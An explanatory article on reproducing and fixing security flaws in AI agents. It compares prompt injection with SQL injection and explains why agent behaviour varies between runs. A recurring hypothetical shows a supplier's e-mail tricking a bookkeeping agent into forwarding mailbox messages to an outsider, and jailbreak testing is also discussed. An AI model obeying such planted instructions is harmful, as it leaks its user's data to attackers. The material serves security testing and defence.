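# Reproducing, finding and fixing security flaws in language-driven AI agents

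## Language-driven agents and how ordinary software flaws are handled

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user by connecting a language model to tools such as files, e-mail, a web browser or a command line. Businesses use agents to sort correspondence, write software and look things up, and an agent doing this work usually has access to data that attackers would like to steal or corrupt. Like all software, agents have security flaws. The people who look for these flaws mostly learned to do so on conventional software, where the routine is to find an input that triggers the flaw, send it to the vendor, wait for a patch and check that the input no longer works.

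That routine assumes that a program will do the same thing each time it is given the same input, and that security rules are written in code. Neither assumption is safe with an agent. The same recorded input can produce different outputs on different runs, a property called non-determinism, and some of the rules that protect an agent are written instructions to a language model or behaviors the model learned in training. Understanding what this changes requires knowing how an agent works and how flaws in ordinary software are normally handled.

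### One agent, one task

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, chooses one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It cannot open a mailbox or save a file without a harness, the ordinary code around the model that turns its output into actions and holds the permissions and approval rules.

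Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to file the invoice that a supplier e-mailed this morning. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the bookkeeper's request into a single text. The model continues that text with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as one for reading messages, and gives the details the tool needs. The harness recognises the format, checks that this agent may read this mailbox, fetches the message and adds its contents to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a second tool call, to save the attachment in the invoices folder. The harness checks that the agent may write there and saves the file. The model runs once more and produces a sentence telling the bookkeeper that the job is done.

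By the second run, the developer, the bookkeeper and the supplier have each written part of the text that the model continues. The supplier may be a stranger, but the supplier's words are in the same sequence as everyone else's, and the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and material to work on.

In this example, the harness could block any write outside the invoices folder. That would be a code-enforced control, a rule that ordinary code applies whatever the model outputs. The developer could instead state in the standing instructions that attachments belong only in the invoices folder. That would be a language control, which works only if a model interprets the text as the developer intended. Trained refusals and models that developers use as filters on other models are also language controls.

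### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the bookkeeper's case, the supplier's message might contain a passage asking the agent to pass on other messages from the mailbox. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In both cases, an outsider writes the text and the user is harmed.

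A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. The user is the attacker. The harm falls on the developer, whose policy the input bypasses, or on third parties if the attacker uses the output against them.

The same wording could be used in either attack. The developer Simon Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. That test is a little wider than the definition above, because it also covers a user who types an override into a company's chatbot. Usage remains loose. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a widely used 2025 list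 of risks in language-model applications puts the two under one heading.

### SQL injection and its cure

A flaw, broadly, is any set of conditions or behaviour that allows someone to violate a system's stated or implied policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property such as confidentiality or authorization. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the rulebook of the international scheme that assigns public numbers to vulnerabilities, combines both ideas in one definition. Keeping them separate is useful with agents because people can agree that an agent broke its rules and still disagree about whether an attacker gains anything by it.

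SQL injection is probably the best-known conventional vulnerability. Applications use the language SQL to send commands to databases. For example, a web page might ask for a customer's name and append whatever the visitor types to a prewritten command that looks up that customer's balance. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, includes a line of code like this. The code works as intended if the visitor types a name, but if the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database receives the developer's command and the visitor's text as one string and executes all of it.

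A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a placeholder (a question mark, in OWASP's example) where the name should go. The database treats that command as fixed and uses the visitor's text only as the value for the placeholder. OWASP describes a visitor who enters a name followed by a condition that is always true. If that text were inserted directly into the command, the condition would make every row in the table match. With a parameterised query, the database instead searches for a customer whose name is the entire string, and presumably finds none.

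This prevents the whole class of flaw because no value can become a command, whatever it contains. Nobody has to recognise an attack or keep a list of dangerous fragments. The older practice of removing suspicious characters from the input gives no such guarantee. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and CISA, the US cyber-security agency, calls this practice brittle and notes that attackers can frequently get round it.

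Products can remain vulnerable long after a fix for a class of flaws exists. The database system MySQL has supported parameterised queries since 2004, yet twenty years later CISA and the FBI wrote their alert because attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to hit thousands of organisations. They describe SQL injection as still prevalent, while David C writes that it is now rare on websites. Both may well be right, since better defaults have protected many websites while some commercial products kept building queries by joining strings.

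GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that developers cannot parameterise every part of a query, and OWASP lists table names, column names and the sort order as the exceptions. For these, OWASP recommends redesigning the query or having the application pick from a fixed list of permitted names. A program that must accept arbitrary names still has to inspect the characters in them.

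### A flaw from discovery to public record

A recent flaw in Django, a Python framework for building websites, lay in that gap. The flaw, CVE-2026-1287, involved column aliases, the temporary names that a query gives to columns in its results. A placeholder can't carry an alias because an alias is a name. The flaw's history is close to a textbook case. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of flaws between finders and vendors, lists the first steps as discovery, reporting, validation and remediation. An older CERT/CC version of the list continues with public awareness and deployment.

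Solomon Kebede discovered that a Django feature called FilteredRelation allowed control characters (invisible characters that do not stand for any letter or digit) in column aliases, which an attacker could use to inject SQL. He reported the flaw privately. Django's security team asks for only a brief description in a first report, along with the versions of Django and Python tested and a minimal, working proof of concept, which is a small program or list of steps that triggers the flaw. The team asks finders to leave out severity scores and lengthy background because anyone on the team can confirm the flaw by running the proof of concept on the same versions.

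Triage comes next, when the vendor first checks whether a report is real, in scope, new and serious. Django's criteria are mostly about scope. The flaw must affect a supported version and a realistic production site, and it doesn't count if the site's own developer failed to check user input. Severity depends mainly on the type of attack. The top category includes SQL injection and attacks that let an outsider run code on the server. The team acknowledges reports within three working days and aims to resolve them within 90 days. It has recently had to add rules about reports generated with language models, many of which describe flaws that do not exist. Reporters who use these tools must verify that the flaw is real and reproducible, and the team closes without reply any report that looks like unverified AI output.

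Then someone has to find the root cause. This is much easier with an input that triggers the flaw every time, because a developer can follow it through the code to the line that mishandles it. Howard (2026), in *File CVE-2026-1287.patch of Package python-Django.42494*, explains that control characters in the aliases could be used for SQL injection. Three other developers reviewed the patch. The version for Django 4.2 changes ten lines in the file that builds queries and 74 lines in one of its test files.

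Django's *Submitting patches* tells contributors that a good patch includes a regression test, which checks the corrected behaviour and guards against the problem's return. The test automatically replays the bad input, and it should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If it fails again a year later, someone has reintroduced the flaw. A single pass is meaningful evidence because the code under test behaves the same way on each run.

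The last step is to assign a public identifier, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets vendors, customers and researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The vendor usually gets the first chance to assign it. Lutra Security's *Potential SQL injection in column aliases via control characters* (2026), a copy of the record, shows that the Django Software Foundation reserved the number on 21 January 2026, the date on the patch, and published it on 3 February. That day, Django released three corrected versions, named Kebede and urged users to upgrade.

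The same release fixed two more SQL injection flaws, one of them also Kebede's and involving column aliases in FilteredRelation. Each flaw got its own CVE number. The CVE Program tells its assigners to give separate numbers to vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently, and it forbids them to base decisions about assigning numbers solely on the type of product, such as artificial intelligence.

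thenote.app's *Django security releases issued* reposts a notice about CVE-2025-57833, an earlier SQL injection flaw that also involved column aliases in FilteredRelation and was found by a different researcher. Judging from the two descriptions, the earlier patch probably blocked some dangerous aliases but missed those with control characters. If so, conventional software also gets partial fixes when developers have to check text for danger because no separate channel is available.

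### Where the comparison breaks down

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and in both, an outsider's text ends up working as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. A database treats commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that difference, but a language model only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He also warns that filters for known bad phrases are a poor substitute, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. Django's maintainers at least had a finite set of characters and a database with an exact grammar when they fell back on inspecting characters.

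David C instead proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege component that a low-privilege attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. The bookkeeper's agent fits this description well because it can read the whole mailbox and strangers can write to it. David C recommends designing as though the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and using ordinary code to limit what those tools can do. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. He argues from how models work, with hedges such as "may never" and "a good chance", and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

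David C is mainly concerned with fixing flaws, while Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, deals with finding them. A tester who suspects SQL injection sends the application inputs containing bits of SQL and compares the responses. A vulnerable application responds differently from a sound one. Because the database is deterministic, the tester learns something reliable from each response about the hidden query and the structure of the data, and uses it to build the next input.

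Selvi then tries the same approach on a small language-model application that is meant to answer "Secure" or "Insecure". The input includes an extra instruction to force the answer "Secure", but the application returns "Insecure". A tester used to SQL would record that the application had resisted the attack. Selvi repeats the identical input and the attack succeeds, because the model can choose each token partly at random. An attack that works one time in five will usually fail on the first try.

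An apparent success can also be false, because a model may invent text that looks like a leaked copy of its secret instructions. Selvi therefore advises testers to repeat each input, or small variations on it, many times and to verify every apparent success, which is easier if the vendor shares the real instructions for comparison. He adds that testing takes longer the less deterministic the model is and the fewer connections the service permits. The article uses a single toy example and gives no counts, so it shows that one failed attempt proves little, but not how common the problem is in real products.

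Conventional tests can give noisy results too. The Django release of February 2026 also fixed a flaw that let an outsider discover valid usernames from small differences in response time, and anyone measuring such differences over a network has to repeat the measurement to see past the noise. But that noise comes from the measurement, and the faulty code does the same thing on every run, whereas a model's own behaviour can change between runs. Selvi allows that certain configurations make a model deterministic, so a tester who could insist on one would get stable responses. That would not make the bookkeeper any safer, because the supplier's message would still reach the model in the same text as the bookkeeper's request.

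## What it means to reproduce a flaw

Reproducing a flaw means triggering it again. Developers do this to watch the failure, vendors to check that a report is true, and both later to find out whether the flaw is still there. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a blog post from a university institute in Linz, Austria, defends proof-of-concept code for the last of these reasons, because anyone can run it to see whether a bug remains in a codebase. For Django's alias flaw, one run on an affected version could serve all three purposes.

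With an agent, these jobs need different evidence, because "it reproduces" can mean four things:

- The identical output recurs. The model produces the same tokens, and therefore the same tool calls, from the same recorded input.
- The same violation recurs under the same configuration. The wording may differ, but the agent breaks the same rule again with the same model, harness, settings and data.
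- The violation recurs at about the same rate, as a share of attempts.
- The same technique works after something changes, such as the wording of the attack, the user's task or the version of the model.

An agent that repeats its output exactly will also repeat its violation, but it can repeat the violation with different output. Neither kind of repetition is much evidence that the technique will still work after something changes.

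### A forwarding flaw in the bookkeeper's agent

Suppose the developer's standing instructions forbid the bookkeeper's agent from sending mail outside the company, but the harness doesn't check recipients. A tester playing the supplier adds a request for other messages from the mailbox to an invoice e-mail. She runs the agent on that e-mail 100 times, restoring the test account after each run. In 20 runs the agent forwards a message to her address. She sends the vendor the e-mail, the model's name, the settings and her count.

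The vendor's engineer does another 100 runs on his own test account, and the agent forwards a message in four of them. The agent picks different messages and introduces them differently, so no two of the 24 successful runs contain the same text, but the same violation occurs in all of them. The difference between her 20 in 100 and his 4 is too large to be explained by chance. The engineer then notices that his test mailbox holds five messages, while hers held three hundred. When he uses a copy of her mailbox, the agent forwards a message in 18 of 100 runs.

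The tester then words the passage in ten other ways, and three of them work at least once. A month later the vendor moves to a newer version of the model. The original e-mail now fails in all 100 runs, but one of the rewordings still works. An engineer who reran only the original would wrongly conclude that the flaw had gone. A failed rerun shows that a bug is gone only if the proof of concept keeps working for as long as the bug exists.

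A developer debugging this flaw needs the same violation under the same configuration. Debugging involves changing one thing, such as a line in the standing instructions, and seeing what happens, so a high reproduction rate saves a lot of time and an unnoticed difference between mailboxes wastes it. An identical output is useful for the narrower job of testing the harness. The developer can save one bad tool call and feed it straight to the harness without running the model, and the harness will send the mail every time until someone adds a check.

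A vendor deciding whether to pay a bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) mostly needs to know that the violation is real. One success on the vendor's own system is enough to show this, provided the evidence comes from the harness's log of sent mail and not from the model's account of what it did. The model's text varies, but ordinary code can check whether a message went to an outside address. JKU similarly suggests that the best uses of language models for finding bugs at present are those with a deterministic verifier. The success rate helps in judging how serious the flaw is, and vendors have their own rules about what a reporter must demonstrate.

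The bookkeeper will never receive the tester's e-mail, so she needs to know whether the technique works with different wording, on other tasks and on next month's model. She also needs to know how often it works, though an attacker who can send her fifty e-mails doesn't need a high success rate. A report good enough to earn a bounty may be of very little use to her.

### Small changes of wording and hidden state

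Non-determinism, where behaviour can vary even though the recorded input stays the same, is easily confused with sensitivity, where a small change of input produces a large change of behaviour. An agent that always forwards mail when it reads one exact passage, and never when it reads a paraphrase, is sensitive but may be deterministic.

Repeating an input and small variations on it, as Selvi advises, is sensible for finding a flaw, but a tester who pools the results can't tell what sort of flaw it is. Suppose two testers each try five wordings on a different agent, with 100 runs of each wording, and count the violations:

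| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Wording E | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that fails on one exact text | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 of 500 |
| Agent that fails at random | 21 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 18 | 100 of 500 |

Both testers could truthfully report a rate of 20 per cent. But for the agent that fails on one exact text, the rate depends entirely on the tester's choice of wordings, and might have been 10 per cent with ten wordings. Readers can tell the two cases apart only from the separate columns.

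The agent that fails on one exact text passes every test of reproduction except the test of technique. It is easy to debug, and a vendor can confirm the report in one run. But an attacker who has the text can copy it and will succeed every time, so the failure of the paraphrases doesn't protect users once the text is known. The four harmless paraphrases are also weak evidence about the thousands that nobody tried. An agent this sensitive to wording could have other isolated texts that set it off, and rerunning the known texts would never find them.

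Hidden state is harder to rule out. Suppose a third agent forwards mail whenever the mailbox contains an unread message from the company's director, and never otherwise. If a fifth of the runs meet that condition, a tester who hasn't recorded the state of the mailbox will see roughly the same failure rate as for the agent that fails at random, so this agent will also seem non-deterministic. The variation disappears if the tester restores the mailbox to the same state before each run. In conventional software, such a flaw is called a Bohrbug. Uppal (2011) defines it in *CMPSCI 691ST*, a set of university lecture notes on computer systems, as a bug that occurs consistently under well-defined but possibly unknown conditions.

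An agent's behavior can depend on many conditions that a bug reporter doesn't know about. The agent may keep notes from earlier sessions, read web pages that change, or have today's date in its standing instructions. A careful reporter can record most of these conditions, but the model's provider controls the rest. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) argues that the characteristics of language models undermine the established ways of making security research reproducible. According to a conference guide's summary, the study found at least one of nine pitfalls in every one of the 72 papers it examined. In one of its case studies, accuracy varied by up to 12% between versions of GPT-4. In another, quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, greatly changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. A bug report that gives only the model's name may therefore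 omit something that determines whether the attack works. These findings are about research papers, but someone reporting a bug in a commercial agent will often know less about the configuration than a researcher does.

Some apparent randomness in hardware also comes from hidden configuration. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* tested models in dozens of setups, and in nearly all cases the results were identical to the last bit as long as the settings stayed fixed. The differences between setups were consistent, but such differences can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the number and type of processors and how many inputs they handled together, even though the model always chose the most probable token. A customer of a hosted model usually can't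 see or control these settings, and setting the seed of the random number generator doesn't guarantee identical results either, as Willison (2025) notes.

### Races, Heisenbugs and flaky tests

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), an article from a security consultancy, treats testing AI systems as fundamentally different from traditional security testing, which it describes as testing deterministic software. That description is arguably too simple, since race conditions can make ordinary software behave differently from one run to the next.

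A race condition is a flaw whose effect depends on the order in which parts of a program run. Suppose an account holds £100 and two requests to withdraw £80 arrive together. If each request checks the balance before the other has subtracted anything, the bank pays out £160. If one request arrives a few milliseconds later, the program correctly refuses it. The attacker sends the same two requests in both cases, so the same recorded input can produce different outcomes.

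Such flaws are old and may be typical of software in use. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed the failures of a commercial fault-tolerant system and pointed out that faults in production software are often transient. That makes sense, because testing before release tends to catch the bugs that fail every time. Of the 132 software faults Gray counted in one set of error logs, only one came back when a second process retried the operation. He called the others Heisenbugs. Uppal defines a Heisenbug more narrowly, as a bug that disappears or changes under standard debugging techniques. One of his examples appears in the optimised program but vanishes in debug mode, because debug mode often clears the memory first.

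Gray's remedy was to retry the operation. A transaction undoes the half-finished work, a backup process takes over, and the operation usually succeeds the second time. This works well for accidental faults, but an attacker can also retry, so a transient failure only delays the attack.

Tests can also be flaky, which means they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Some check for a result before another part of the program has had time to produce it. Others depend on data that an earlier test left behind, a case of hidden state, so they pass in one order and fail in another. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examines 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, classifies the root causes and describes the usual repairs. The sample leaves out tests that nobody managed to fix, but it shows that developers could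 often trace the flakiness to something they could edit.

Record and replay made some of the remaining cases manageable. A tool such as rr, originally developed at Mozilla, records whatever could make one run differ from the next, including the order in which threads run, data from the network and clock readings. It can then repeat that run exactly, as often as the developer likes, so a failure that happened once in ten thousand runs will happen on every replay once it has been recorded. Recording can disturb the timing and hide a race, so rr also has a mode that shuffles the order of the threads to bring out rare failures.

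Non-determinism alone doesn't make agents a new problem. Conventional software can also produce different outputs on repeated runs, a race condition can occur at one rate on a busy server and another on a laptop, and testers had to account for hidden state long before anyone built an agent.

### Hardware faults, timing attacks and language models

Thomas Dullien, who works on computer security and reverse engineering, argued in September 2026 that hardware faults, timing attacks and now language models have each removed a kind of determinism.

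In *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*, Seaborn and Dullien used a fault in memory chips to take control of an operating system. Memory chips hold bits in rows, and repeatedly activating the same rows can flip bits in the rows next to them. One program can therefore change memory that belongs to another, even though the operating system is supposed to keep them apart. Many memory modules made from 2010 onwards had the fault, including modules from all three big manufacturers. A program with no mistakes in its code could still do something the code didn't provide for, because the memory no longer held what the program had written there.

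On a given memory module, Rowhammer bit flips tend to recur in the same places, so an attacker can search for a useful one and then rely on it. Another module of the same model may flip in other places or not at all. Someone reporting a Rowhammer attack could therefore find, like the tester with three hundred messages in her mailbox, that it works every time on their own machine and never on the vendor's.

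Timing attacks fit the argument less well. Gruss (2024), in *Faulting Hardware from Software and Sustainable Mitigations*, explains that a new processor feature that creates a timing difference exposes to the user whatever variable causes it. For example, a program might compare a password letter by letter and stop at the first wrong one, so that a slightly slower refusal reveals a correct first letter. The program still gives the same answer on every run, but the programmer can no longer assume that the answer is all an outsider can observe. This seems to be a loss of determinism only in the broad sense that the programmer's description of a system is no longer enough to predict what an attacker can see or do.

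Language models fit both the broad sense and the narrow one, because part of an agent's description is in English and even a complete record of the text the model received may not determine the next tool call.

Some years earlier, Gruss had concluded from the hardware cases that the layers of a modern computer interact in ways too complex for formal analysis. He told a security conference that computer science should adopt methods from natural sciences such as biology, according to PortSwigger's *Abandon formal methods and treat PCs like lab rats* (2020). That advice suits agents at least as well, since a tester checks the four claims about reproduction by experiment. Still, engineers could do more than measure Rowhammer and timing attacks. Manufacturers could refresh memory rows more often, and programmers could rewrite a password check so that it always takes the same time.

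### What a replay shows the developer

A developer who replays the two withdrawals can stop the program at any point and see the second request read the balance after the first has checked it but before the first has subtracted anything. The fix is to put a lock around the lines that check and subtract, so that they run as one step and no order of the two requests can overdraw the account. Because the fix works for every order, the developer doesn't need to know how often the race occurred.

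This works because lines of code have fixed meanings. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this property semantic preservation. When a programmer writes an addition in Python, the language guarantees that the interpreter will add, and any other operation would be a bug in Python. The rules for combining small pieces of code into large systems are also deterministic, so a developer can change one piece and work out what the whole system will do.

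The harness can also replay an agent's run exactly, by storing every token the model produced and feeding the same tokens back later. Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen of the security company Dreadnode presented work along these lines at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. *black hat usa 2026*, a set of notes on the talks (Arent, 2026), describes a replay engine that makes a non-deterministic AI attacker reproducible, so that the team could score an automated defender against what the attacker had verifiably done. The defender's score rose from 55% to 75% over six rounds of improvement. The team didn't need to know why the attacker chose its actions, because they were testing the defender.

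It matters a great deal for the bookkeeper's vendor. Replaying the run in which the agent forwarded a message shows that the model gave some probability to a token that began a call to the mail tool, and that the harness happened to draw it. The code that did the arithmetic and the code that drew the token were both correct, and the same lines executed in the same way on the same model in a run where the agent behaved well. This flaw has no equivalent of the gap between checking the balance and subtracting from it, and a developer could not stop the agent from obeying suppliers by changing a line in the model's code.

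The replay shows that the harness passed on a message to an outside address without checking the recipient. A developer can add that check and test it against the stored tool call, after which the agent cannot forward mail to strangers. But the model will be as likely as before to do what the supplier's e-mail asks. If the next e-mail asks for a change to the bank details on an invoice, the recipient check won't apply.

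## Why the same input gives different behaviour

The random draw that led the bookkeeper's agent to forward a message is the best-known reason agents vary, and the easiest to switch off. An agent can still vary without it, because the computed probabilities can differ slightly when the server is busy, and because the provider, the developer and other people keep changing the model and the text it reads.

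### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the temperature, which the developer can usually set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

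Suppose the agent has just read the supplier's e-mail and only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. One, with a score of 2.0, begins the call that files the invoice. The other, with a score of 0.6, begins the call that forwards a message. At a temperature of 1, the forwarding token's probability is exp(0.6) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.6)), or 1.82 / 9.21, which is about 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles each score before the exponential, and the probability falls to 3.32 / 57.92, or about 6%. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the software then takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

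The developer could therefore cut this agent's failure rate from 20% to 6%, or to zero, by lowering the temperature, but the flaw would remain. A lower temperature makes the second-best token rarer without changing which token is best. At temperature zero, the agent files the invoice only because filing has the higher score. If rewording the e-mail raises the forwarding score by 1.5, the agent will forward a message every time.

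Other settings have similar effects. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. At a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 75%, the filing token exceeds the threshold alone, so the agent never forwards anything. Raising the threshold to 90% allows the forwarding token to be drawn again. Two people who test the same model with different thresholds could therefore disagree about whether the flaw exists.

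Developers have good reasons to keep some randomness. Joshi and colleagues point out that always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text, and that models do better on mathematics problems when they sample several lines of reasoning and take the most common answer.

Anyone with the seed can normally repeat the random draws used in sampling, because a computer's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. But the same draws give the same tokens only if the probabilities are also the same.

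### Rounding and other people's requests

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The order of addition then affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example, where 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

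0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for such a large number, so it disappears. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. The post also shows that adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals, all tiny, when the numbers should add up to zero. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding in a different order can change the scores' last digits.

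Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that are identical to the last bit, even though a graphics processor does many calculations at once. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects a common explanation for the changing order of additions, which is that the processor adds up results in whatever order they finish.

According to the lab, the order in which numbers are added depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch to use the processor efficiently. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. When it is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, add the pieces on separate cores and then combine the subtotals. If a customer sends the same text at noon and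 at midnight, the numbers may be added in two different orders.

The server does the same thing every time it receives the same complete list of requests. A customer sees only her own request, so the server looks non-deterministic to her. An agent that misbehaves at one batch size but not at another has what conventional programmers would call a Bohrbug, a bug that recurs reliably under the same conditions, but nobody outside the data centre can observe the batch size.

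A difference in the last digits usually changes nothing, because the same token still has the highest score. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny numerical change can put butter ahead. The model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the recipe may differ too.

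Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by prompting a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

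In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time to get reference outputs, then repeated them on a server that was batching requests under load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched for all 512 tokens. But once an output diverged, it rarely matched the reference again for more than a token or so. Longer outputs are more likely to diverge because any token can be the first to differ. If each token had a 99.9% chance of matching, a 500-token answer would match completely only about 61% of the time.

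Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, came across the problem while testing jailbreaks against seven safeguards. They reran 700 attack prompts and compared the responses with the originals. The prompts were byte-identical and the model used greedy decoding, yet 6.3% of the responses differed. These matched the originals for a median of 448 characters before diverging, and the new text was still coherent. They attribute the differences to near-tied tokens and to variation in how the server had assembled the batches.

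That is about one prompt in sixteen, which is much less variation than in the Feynman experiment, where each distinct text accounted for less than 8% of the runs. The models were different, and a 1,000-token biography probably contains more near-ties than a typical response to a jailbreak. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared each response with only one rerun. Their figure counts changes in the text, which don't necessarily turn a refusal into compliance. Still, a vendor who reruns a jailbreak once at temperature zero can't assume that the model will produce the response in the report.

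### Which tokens are likely to change

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each token's probability changed between runs of the same question. The study ran a set of exam questions on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using four types of processor. It ran each question 50 times in batches with other randomly chosen questions, and compared probabilities only up to the point where the texts began to differ.

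Most token probabilities hardly changed over the 50 runs. The highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the tokens examined, and the difference reached 5% for roughly 1% of them. The large changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 were much more stable, even though the scores of those tokens varied just as much.

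The difference follows from the softmax formula. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes either token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.04, a probability of 50% changes by about one percentage point, while a probability of 99% changes by only about 0.04 of a point.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how much a model's output is likely to vary. This could help testers whose provider reveals token probabilities. If the agent was almost certain of every token up to the bad tool call, the run will probably repeat at temperature zero. If the probabilities of filing and forwarding were 49% and 51%, it may not. The variation grew with batch size but was similar for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. However, all the experiments used a single processor, and Fu and colleagues warn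 that models spread over several processors may vary in other ways.

They also argue that rounding matters above temperature zero, because numerical noise can swap the order of two tokens, while changing the temperature can't. That's true, but the effect on a failure rate is likely to be small. In the example with a 20% chance of forwarding, a change of 0.04 in the gap between the scores would move the rate by about 0.6 of a percentage point, too little to notice in 100 runs. At temperature zero, the same change would have no effect because filing scores well above forwarding. If an agent fails in one run out of five at an ordinary temperature, sampling and hidden state are more likely causes than rounding.

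### Deterministic serving and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs a graphics processor uses to run a model. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 descriptions of Feynman were identical.

Deterministic software is slower because the processor can no longer rearrange its work to suit the load. In a test of 1,000 short outputs from a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The lab had not put much effort into optimising it.

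LMSYS also adopted the idea. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published the same month, describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that serves models to users. It reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the original work. Users can also attach a seed to each request, so that the same input and seed give the same sample even above temperature zero. They can still get varied answers by changing the seed. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

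A single request that needs determinism can slow the whole batch, an effect that averages can hide. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

Their alternative is to generate tokens as usual and check them afterwards. The server periodically recomputes the last few dozen tokens in a batch of fixed shape, where the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If they don't, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction, and customers who don't ask for determinism avoid the extra work. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that their shape is always fixed. In its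 tests, checking afterwards was competitive when few requests needed determinism, but slower than both padding and batch-invariant kernels when all of them did.

Support for deterministic modes has widened but is still incomplete. vLLM is another widely used serving program. Its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes its deterministic mode as a beta feature that runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors. An earlier version listed only Nvidia's more recent data-centre chips.

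In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether these modes do what their names suggest. They point out that a server varies more than batch size. It may also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Under their definition, a system is deterministic only if the same model, configuration, prompt and random sampler state always produce the same scores, down to the last bit, regardless of these variations.

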